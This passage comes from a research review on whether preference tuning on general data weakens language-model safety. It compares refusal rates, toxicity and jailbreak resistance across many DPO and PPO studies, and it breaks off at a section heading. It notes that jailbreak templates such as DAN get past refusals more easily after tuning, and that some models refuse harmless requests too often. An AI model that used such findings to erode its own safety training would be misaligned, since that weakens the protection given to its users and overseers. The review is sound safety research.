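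where $c$ is positive and neither $c$ nor $k$ depends on $z$. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, presumably including whatever makes both words negative, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with negation, and it can happen to line up with "Yes".

Longer answers behave similarly, except that the overlap between the hidden states of the two answers also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with a score they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

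$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\;\sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h^l_k$ is the corresponding state for the rejected answer. A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the score on general instruction data, they ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of CHES. Chosen answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more of it as the scores rose.

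So displacement does occur with general instruction data, at least for pairs of similar answers. Whether it damages safety is a separate question, and Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used a different kind of data. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and had each model write two answers to every prompt. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, they used a reward model to pick the winner. They then ran DPO on the pairs, solely to make the models refuse more.

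After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training resembled the choice between "No" and "Never". Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised them, but by less.

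This is strong evidence that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of what its pairs prefer. It does not test transfer, because every training prompt was a safety prompt and safety was the ability that declined. General instruction data contains few pairs of refusals, so tuning on it should rarely cause harm this way. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning, given how well DPO has worked there. Song and colleagues argue that it can even be desirable, because if both answers in a pair are mediocre, a good model should shift probability from both to a better answer that is not in the data.

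### Refusal after DPO on UltraFeedback

A more direct test is to measure a model's refusals before and after tuning it on general instruction data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a study of how the last text used in pretraining affects later training. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from early in its pretraining and trained copies of it on different final batches of text. Every copy then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

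Before DPO, the three copies below refused between 88% and 90% of harmful requests on average. The table shows how far DPO lowered their refusal rates, in percentage points. AdvBench and BeaverTails are also collections of harmful prompts.

| Harmful prompts | No extra text | Extra web text | Extra safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
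| XSTest, unsafe half | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Each figure is an average over three runs, and the differences between runs were much smaller than the effect. Pythia, another 1-billion-parameter model, lost 25.3 points when it was trained on web text before DPO and 10.5 when it was trained on safety text. The OLMo copies trained on web text or safety text lost refusals without learning the preferences well. After DPO, they ordered held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

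A drop in refusals can overstate the loss of safety, however. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of each answer. A separate classifier agreed with the count on 97–99% of answers, so the drop was real, but a small, barely pretrained model may not be able to give much dangerous help. When the researchers checked the answers for harmful content, the web-text and safety-text copies differed at most weakly, despite the gap in their refusal rates. The safety-text copy also refused more borderline but harmless requests, so part of what DPO eroded was probably a general readiness to refuse, whether or not the request was harmful.

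Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on checkable answers to train the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points for the web-text copy and 6.1 points for the safety-text copy. Training on arithmetic prompts neither rewards nor discourages refusal, and penalizing drift on those prompts did not preserve it.

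### Bias, truthfulness and privacy

Preference tuning might harm abilities other than refusal. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested five aspects of trustworthiness. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for preference tuning on human judgments.) They used three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model.

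The changes below are averages over the four models and both methods, measured from the base model.

| Aspect | Test | Change from the base model | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text | Negligible | A slight rise in SFT, then a slight fall in PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement up 150% | SFT |
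| Ethics | Say whether 983 morally wrong actions are wrong | Missed wrongs down 31%, from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Keep personal details secret after the user asks for secrecy | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Compared with the base model, three aspects got worse and only one clearly improved. But SFT accounts for most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in bias, so these results support the pessimistic view less than they first appear to. Compared with the SFT model, the clearest harm from preference tuning is the loss of privacy.

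The privacy test gives the model several people's phone numbers, tells it to keep them private, and then asks for one. Li and colleagues think that training on comparisons between more and less helpful answers makes a model more likely to comply with the latest request but does not improve its understanding of why privacy matters. This is close to what the pessimistic view predicts, because preference pairs about ordinary tasks reward answering and rarely reward keeping a secret.

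The stereotype and ethics results may both come largely from a greater readiness to say "Yes" rather than from changes in bias or ethics. Both tests ask the model to choose between "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" counts as the biased answer to every stereotype question and the right answer to every ethics question. A model that had only become readier to say "Yes" would therefore score as more biased and more ethical, as these models did. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the stereotype result alone, suggesting that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users.

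Li and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as general-purpose, but it includes harmlessness pairs, so the better ethics scores may partly reflect direct training. The toxicity results may too, because the rejected answers in the training data were more toxic on average than the chosen ones (0.18 against 0.13 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1), which directly pushed PPO and DPO toward less toxic answers. None of the five tests measured whether the models refuse harmful requests.

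### Harmless fine-tuning in nine languages

The broadest evidence on harmless data, safety and language together comes from supervised fine-tuning. Unlike preference tuning, this method uses no rejected answers and usually no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the evidence serves only as a comparison. Both methods raise the question of whether training on harmless requests weakens refusals that the data don't cover.

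For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 everyday prompts with answers in English and checked by hand that none touched on safety. They machine-translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then tuned six models that could already follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and two came from each of the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. The study covers 357 models, counting the six untuned originals, the versions tuned across nine languages with three random seeds and one or three passes over the data, and some extra runs to check the settings.

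They measured how often each model complied with SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the language it was tuned on. Native speakers had reviewed and corrected the translations. The table shows compliance with the English prompts for the smallest model in each family after one pass over the data. The last column comes from a gentler version of the training.

| Model | Tuning language | Before | After, main setting | After, gentler setting |
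|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 44.1% |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 36.8% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 42.1% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 46.0% |

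Gemma-3-1B was the worst affected. Tuning on a thousand harmless English examples more than doubled its compliance with harmful English requests, from 30.2% to 65.5%. Tuning on any of the other languages except Irish also raised it sharply. The Irish data had the poorest translations, with 17% of a checked sample inaccurate, which may explain the exception.

After tuning in Portuguese, the larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. English tuning barely changed its compliance, and tuning in other languages generally reduced its compliance with English prompts. A developer who tested only in English could have missed this increase and concluded that the model had become safer.

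Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with English prompts instead fell after tuning in almost every language, and tuning in Hindi reduced its compliance with Hindi prompts from 42.3% to 4.8%. This may be a sign of damage rather than better safety, because the model also became less likely to comply with harmless instructions. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general quality was collapsing.

For the other models, general ability does not explain the changes in safety. Hawkins and colleagues compared compliance with scores on a short version of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, and found only a weak and inconsistent link. Compliance rose in both Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, though Gemma's MMLU score rose and Llama's fell. A developer who checks only that a tuned model still does well on general benchmarks could therefore miss a large drop in refusals.

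The amount that tuning changes a model does not reliably predict how much refusal it loses, either. In five of the six models, English tuning shifted the internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts the most, but it often changed compliance the least. Lu and colleagues saw something similar in a single-run check with DPO. The parameters of their web-text and safety-text models changed by almost exactly the same amount, but the web-text model lost many more refusals. These checks are small, but they make it less likely that a penalty on overall drift will also protect refusal, because two changes of equal size can affect it very differently.

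### Learning rates and model size

A sceptic could object that such experiments exaggerate the harm by training small models too aggressively. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and Hawkins and colleagues deliberately chose a strong setting to bring out the risks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Their gentler setting cut the multiplier on the added parameters from 8 to 2.

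The reply is partly right. With the gentler setting, English tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance by about 14 points instead of 35, and Llama-3.2-1B's by only half a point. But Portuguese and Hindi tuning raised Llama's by about 8 points. Training for three passes over the data seldom changed the English results much, while five passes often reduced compliance to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

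Other studies of SFT also find that the learning rate matters. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5\times10^{-5}$, and the paper recommends a lower rate as a simple safeguard. But *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model, which was initially the least safe of those tested, still lost much of its safety at $2\times10^{-5}$. Higher rates also generally gave better results on the target tasks, so developers have a reason not to choose the safest setting.

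Preference tuning typically uses far lower learning rates. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on OLMo models at $5\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the nominal rate in the nine-language study. The effective gap is smaller, because the nine-language study used LoRA, which works best at higher rates than full training. Refusal in the OLMo models still fell by 24 to 38 points. Cutting the rate to $2\times10^{-7}$ made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

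The objection about small models is stronger. In the nine-language study, the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters generally changed less than the smallest ones. Hawkins and colleagues also tuned three larger models in English and Hindi with the gentler setting. Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant with harmful English prompts, especially after English tuning, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. The effect therefore persists at 8 billion parameters, but its direction depends on the model family.

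The amount of pretraining may matter as much as size. The OLMo models whose refusals fell so much were pretrained on only about 49 billion tokens. When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of the same model pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, the web-text copy still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts and 84.7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts after DPO. DPO on UltraFeedback barely changed the safety score of Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model.

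*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides further evidence against severe harm in larger models, though for a different kind of safety. Plaut tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as agents that used simulated tools for tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. The models were trained with DPO, first on pairs in which the chosen behaviour was safer, then on pairs in which it was more helpful. After the second round, 84% of the safety gain remained, relative to models trained only for helpfulness, although Plaut had expected much of it to be lost.

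This result conflicts with the pessimistic view less than it seems to. Both rounds used the same set of tasks, so the second round's drift penalty applied in situations where the model had just learned to be careful. General instruction data, by contrast, includes few of the harmful requests that a model has learned to refuse. Plaut also distinguishes the finding from earlier work on chat models, because most of the tasks were legitimate requests where safety depended on acting carefully and refusing would often have been wrong.

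## The case that the choice of preference data decides the result

The third view is that preference tuning moves a model towards whatever the annotators rewarded, so it has no general tendency to help or harm abilities outside its training data. The model should refuse more if annotators chose refusals over harmful answers, even in a small share of the pairs, and less if they chose the harmful answers. If the pairs never offered that choice, the model should refuse about as often as before.

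The DPO loss gives this argument a precise form. For a single pair with margin $m=\beta\,[\lambda_\theta(x,y_w)-\lambda_\theta(x,y_l)]$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The formula has no term that depends on whether an answer refuses or complies. At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 whichever answer is labelled "chosen", so swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the gradient. Two annotators who disagree about the same two answers therefore push the model in opposite directions on the first step. The symmetry weakens later, and a push towards refusals doesn't guarantee more of them, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained on pairs of similar refusals.

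### Fourteen sets of pairs, one starting model

A fair test of this view changes only the data and keeps the model and method fixed. Ivison and colleagues ran the largest such comparison that includes a safety score. They took Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and ran DPO on it separately with 14 sets of preference pairs, using the same learning rate, the same $\beta$ and three passes over the data. The 14 sets come from 13 distinct collections because UltraFeedback appears twice. In one version GPT-4's overall score decides each pair, and in the other (the "fine-grained" version) the average of its four separate ratings does.

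The safety score averages the ToxiGen score, reversed so that higher is safer, with the F1 score on XSTest. In the table, "synthetic" means that models generated the data.

| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 |
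| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | Synthetic | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| PRM800k (maths) | Human | 6,949 | 91.9 | 43.4 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 91.5 | 46.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | Human | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 90.5 | 46.2 |
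| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 as judge | Synthetic | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

Safety rose in seven runs and fell in seven. In 12 of the 14 runs, it ended within 2.3 points of the starting score, but in the two runs on Chatbot Arena votes it fell by 24.5 and 33.7 points. The amount of data cannot explain those two drops, because several much larger datasets barely lowered it. Human judgment alone cannot explain them either, because HelpSteer and HH-RLHF also come from people and did not cause similar drops.

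This is good evidence against the idea that preference tuning erodes safety whatever the data, but weaker evidence against the idea that tuning helps, because the starting score was already high. The two datasets with the highest scores also involve some direct safety training. HH-RLHF includes harmlessness pairs, and Nectar was used by its makers to train Starling-7B, a model meant to be more helpful and more harmless. Among the other datasets, the largest gain is 0.8 points, from StackExchange.

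The Arena votes also improved instruction following more than any other collection except UltraFeedback. A developer who measured only instruction following would have considered them among the best data available.

### The Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had received about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. Ivison and colleagues used two public releases of these votes, leaving out ties and conversations with more than one turn.

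They explain the fall in safety in a single sentence, suggesting that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. They did not test this, for example by checking how people had voted on harmful requests.

*EvalTree* (2025) later examined Arena votes using an automatic moderation tool from OpenAI, which flagged 4.72% of the prompts in the study's data as toxic. In some pairs, the tool flagged only one of the two answers, often because the other model had refused. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.9% of these pairs and the other answer in 28.0%, and called a tie in 21.1%. Without the ties, which Ivison and colleagues also removed, the toxic answer wins about 64% of the votes.

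If the same share of prompts in the 2024 release is toxic, about 1,600 of its 34,269 pairs have a toxic prompt. The tool misses many toxic prompts, so the real number is probably higher. Even so, a small minority of the pairs may have caused most of a 34-point fall.

Two other studies support the explanation less strongly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared general Arena votes with two other human preference datasets, MultiPref and PRISM. Unlike the other two, the Arena votes barely favored answers that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. This pattern is closer to indifference to toxicity than to a preference for it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined how people responded to models' answers in two large sets of chats, one from the group behind Chatbot Arena. Users tended to praise models that went along with improper requests, often to coax them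 further. But refusals made up less than 3% of answers, and they were no more common among the answers that drew complaints.

The explanation is therefore plausible, but the votes alone cannot establish it. A direct test would keep the Arena prompts and answers, reverse the votes that favoured toxic answers, and run DPO again. If safety then held steady, the original votes would be the cause of the decline. Researchers would first need to know which preferences the votes contain, including ones nobody thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find what a dataset rewards without a list of candidate traits, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break data down into a small number of active features. The paper separately identifies which preferences a dataset can measure. This matters a great deal for refusal, because pairs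 in which both models comply cannot show whether people would have preferred a refusal.

### What an average of two tests can hide

The safety score is an average of ToxiGen and XSTest scores, so a score of 58.1 is not enough to tell which kind of safety the model lost. Ivison and colleagues do not publish the two scores separately for the 14 runs, but an appendix on reward models gives the starting model's XSTest score as 85.3. Its average was 91.8, so its ToxiGen score must have been about 98.3, meaning that about 1.7% of its continuations were toxic. These figures are enough to work out the two extreme explanations for each Arena result.

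| | Arena 2023 | Arena 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety score | 67.3 | 58.1 |
| XSTest F1, if only XSTest changed | 36.3 | 17.9 |
| Toxic continuations, if only ToxiGen changed | 50.7% | 69.1% |

The Arena results are consistent with very different models. At one extreme, an F1 of 17.9 could mean that the model refuses only about 20 of the 200 unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones. At the other extreme, the model refuses exactly as before but writes something hateful more than two-thirds of the time when given the opening of a hateful text. The actual behavior is probably somewhere in between. The Arena runs are strong evidence that preference data can damage safety, but they don't show how much of the damage was to refusal.

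The stable scores could also conceal changes. If F1 rose by three points and the share of toxic continuations rose by three percentage points, the average would not move. F1 itself can stay nearly the same while a model's behavior changes. A model that refuses 160 of the unsafe prompts and 15 of the 250 safe ones scores 85.3. A model that refuses 190 unsafe prompts and 55 safe ones scores 85.4, although it is much stricter and more irritating to use. The score of 91.9 for fine-grained UltraFeedback therefore rules out a collapse in safety, but the model may still have become somewhat more or less willing to refuse.

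### Does the algorithm matter?

Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on five of the collections. They cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and each PPO run used a reward model trained on the same pairs as the matching DPO run. On average, PPO scored 2.3 points higher on safety, and the paper lists safety among the areas where PPO improves most on DPO.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
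|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

Almost all of PPO's safety advantage comes from the Arena votes. On the other four collections, the difference is less than one point either way, and PPO averages 0.2 points worse. PPO's overall lead across all abilities was statistically significant, but a paired t-test on these five safety differences gives a p-value of about 0.4. The table gives no reason to expect PPO to be safer in general.

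PPO may still be safer than DPO when the data reward harmful answers. With the Arena votes, PPO lost 12.4 safety points and DPO lost 24.5. One possible reason is that PPO scores only answers that the model writes. A model that already refuses most harmful requests seldom writes the toxic answers that voters liked, so training has few chances to reward them. DPO trains directly on toxic answers that other models wrote. DPO also made three passes over the prompts while PPO made one, which may also have contributed. Nobody has separated these explanations for the Arena data, and a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Both methods made the model less safe, as the data-centred view predicts.

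*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other methods can differ more. The study applied four methods to the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, using the same 9,686 general pairs and 10,796 safety pairs. PPO and DPO produced the safest models. ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen answers with a preference term and uses no reference model, produced the least safe, and its safety dropped sharply on prompts unlike those in training. Because more than half of the pairs taught safety directly, the study doesn't test whether the effects of tuning on general data transfer to safety. But it shows that different methods can produce different levels of safety from the same data, which rules out the strongest version of the data-centred view, that the method is irrelevant.

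### Judges and prompts

The 14 sets of preference pairs differ simultaneously in prompts, answers, judges and size, so the comparison shows that the choice of data matters a great deal, but not which difference is responsible. The usual version of this view is that what the judges rewarded matters most.

Some of Ivison and colleagues' smaller experiments come closer to separating the effects of prompts, ratings and judge. Using UltraFeedback's fine-grained ratings instead of its overall score, with the same prompts and judge, changed safety by only 0.2 points. They also split UltraFeedback by prompt source, with GPT-4 as the judge throughout. Safety then ranged from 92.2 with 2,339 prompts from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, to 87.5 with about 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT.

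Prompts can therefore affect safety even when the judge stays the same, although the subsets also differ in size. ShareGPT is the part of UltraFeedback most like Chatbot Arena because its prompts come from real users. Real users' requests may explain a little of the Arena result, but ShareGPT's 4.3-point fall is far smaller than the Arena falls of 24 and 34 points. The other prompt sources also seem to have offset ShareGPT's fall, since the full collection scored 91.9.

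*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a study of instruction following, provides the clearest evidence that the judge matters. It used 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a list of weighted yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the text is in Spanish. The 7-billion-parameter model being tuned then wrote two answers. The larger model scored both against every requirement, with help from small programs where code could check the answer exactly. The answer with the higher weighted average became the chosen one, and DPO used the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement.

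The researchers repeated the procedure, replacing the checklist with other judges. The instructions and the model were the same, but each judge also affected which pairs passed the filter. The table shows two of the five benchmarks. IFEval tests constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and InFoBench tests a broader range of requirements.

| Judge used to choose between answers | IFEval | InFoBench |
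|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with UltraFeedback's four criteria | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with a single overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |

Tuning raised the IFEval score when the checklist was the judge and lowered it with every other judge. The differences are small, and the researchers noticed moderate variation between runs, but the data-centred view predicts this pattern, in which a change of judge can turn a gain into a loss.

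The checklist was much less accurate at judging safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. This may be because its requirements come from the instruction, so a checklist for a harmful request would tend to reward answers that provide the harmful help. Every checklist also gives heavy weight to addressing the request directly, which a refusal may not do. The study warns that the method is not a substitute for safety training.

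That result describes the judge, but the study did not test whether the tuned model refused fewer harmful requests. The researchers had removed toxic conversations from the training data, so the judge's weakness would seldom have affected which answers it chose. A poor judge of safety also need not produce an unsafe model. Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, was right on only 52.2% of RewardBench's safety pairs, barely better than guessing, yet PPO with that reward model left the tuned model's safety score unchanged at 91.8.

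These results are consistent with each other if we distinguish a judge that cannot recognise harm from one that prefers harmful responses. A judge that cannot recognise harm makes errors in both directions that largely cancel, so training does not consistently shift the model in either direction. A preference for harmful responses consistently shifts the model towards compliance, as the Arena votes seem to have done.

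### Choosing data without measuring safety

Developers usually choose preference data by its effect on general benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues did this systematically in 2025, using DPO to train eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five open preference datasets. They write that language and safety labels "are not significantly correlated with post-training performance", so they ignored both labels when assembling their own dataset, UltraMix.

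The remark is not evidence that unsafe or non-English pairs make no difference to safety or language ability. "Performance" here means 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, maths and code, none of which tests refusals or languages other than English. The remark is also based on the group's earlier study of SFT data, and the DPO study did not test it again. These collections contain so few unsafe samples that there would be little variation to correlate with performance.

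Within the abilities it measured, the study supports the view that data matter. UltraMix takes 81% of its pairs from TuluDPO, the best of the five collections, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It keeps mainly pairs that have clear prompts and for which a separate reward model's ranking matches the original choice. In most of the collections, only 70–80% of pairs had matching rankings. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average score rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with TuluDPO and to 56.0 with UltraMix.

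The evidence on languages is much thinner. Ivison and colleagues did not test multilingual performance, and neither did the other broad comparison of preference data. The closest result is from Dang and colleagues. Their model did better in languages absent from its preference data when it was tuned on five languages rather than on English alone.

Djuhera and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with the data-centred view. One of their collections, Code-Preference-Pairs, consists entirely of programming tasks. They used it to tune the Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the same SFT data and DPO settings for both. Both models improved by about 12 points on a coding benchmark, but their results differed outside programming. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Llama model fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while the Qwen model went from 59.2 to 59.6.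 On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the Llama model lost 7 points and the Qwen model gained 0.4. The effect of a preference collection therefore depends partly on the model being tuned.

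## Does safety come from the preference pairs or from the starting model?

If the effect of a preference dataset depends on the model being tuned, the safety of the finished model is poor evidence about the dataset. The model may have learned caution from the preference pairs, or it may have been cautious already and lost some of that caution. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests before DPO and 87.2 after. Meta's own chat model, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, averaged 75.2, so someone comparing only the finished models could wrongly conclude that the preference pairs had made Tülu 3 safer.

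The safety score should rise from 93.1 if the optimistic view is right and fall if the pessimistic view is right. Under the data-centred view, it should rise or fall depending on whether the preferred responses in the pairs are safer or less safe. To distinguish between these views, we need to know how safe the starting model was and what the pairs contained. Both are public for Tülu 3, and a later study tuned the same starting model on three other sets of pairs.

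### The delta learning hypothesis

That study, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two answers even if it already writes better answers than both. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, by any standard. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$, where SFT on the chosen answer does not help the model, because that answer is no better than what the model already writes, but preference tuning on the pair raises the quality of the model's answers above $\mu(x,y_w)$.

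Geng and colleagues first tried this using the number of bold section headings as a trivial measure of quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed.

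They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, with parameters $\theta_w$, to those of a less accurate teacher, with parameters $\theta_l$. The average update to the student then points in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|}-\frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

Since the first teacher is closer to the truth than the second, the difference between them points partly towards the truth, even if both are worse than the student. The student improves unless the teachers' errors reinforce its own, which is rare when there are many parameters. For an 80% accurate student with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

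By the same reasoning, if the model that writes the chosen answers is better at most things but easier to jailbreak, tuning should make the student easier to jailbreak too.

For the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model before DPO. In the original Tülu 3 data, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues built three cheaper datasets from the same prompts, minus some duplicates, without using a judge to rate the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The best of these datasets slightly outperformed the original on 11 benchmarks of general ability.

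### Plain refusal and jailbreak resistance

Geng and colleagues report the safety results in an appendix. They use XSTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest to measure refusal, and three tests of disguised or manipulative requests to measure jailbreak resistance. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Preference data | General ability | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
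| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |

Refusal never moved by more than 0.6 points, though with a starting score of 96.2 it had little room to rise.

The average hides two small, opposite changes. HarmBench scores fell in all four runs, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, while XSTest scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9. This version of XSTest gives credit both for refusing unsafe prompts and for answering harmless ones. A model that had become slightly less likely to refuse prompts of either kind would produce this pattern, but the combined XSTest score can't confirm that this happened.

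Jailbreak resistance fell in every run, by up to 15.4 points. The clearest comparison is between HarmBench and Do-Anything-Now (DAN), which inserts HarmBench requests into templates written to make a model ignore its rules. With the original Tülu 3 pairs, the HarmBench score fell from 98.8 to 95.3 and the DAN score from 87.7 to 68.7. DAN has 300 prompts, so the fall in its score is too large to be explained by sampling error. The tuned model still refused nearly all the plain requests but complied much more often than before when the requests were inserted into a template.

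Preference tuning could plausibly affect responses to jailbreaks more than responses to plain harmful requests. A jailbreak is usually a set of instructions, such as to play a character who has no rules, and general preference pairs reward following instructions. A plain harmful request relies less on this tendency. A transfer test that used only plain requests would have missed most of the harm here.

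However, the division between the two groups is rough. About 45% of WildGuardTest's prompts are adversarial, yet scores on it stayed at 98.5 or above, possibly because the SFT data included 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection from the same project, with close overlaps removed. The SFT data also included a collection related to WildJailbreakTest. With the Tülu 3 pairs, the score on that test fell by 5.3 points, less than on DAN (19.0) or JailbreakTrigger (8.8). Preference tuning may weaken refusals less when the SFT data contained similar prompts than when the model has to generalise.

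### Do the two answering models explain the fall?

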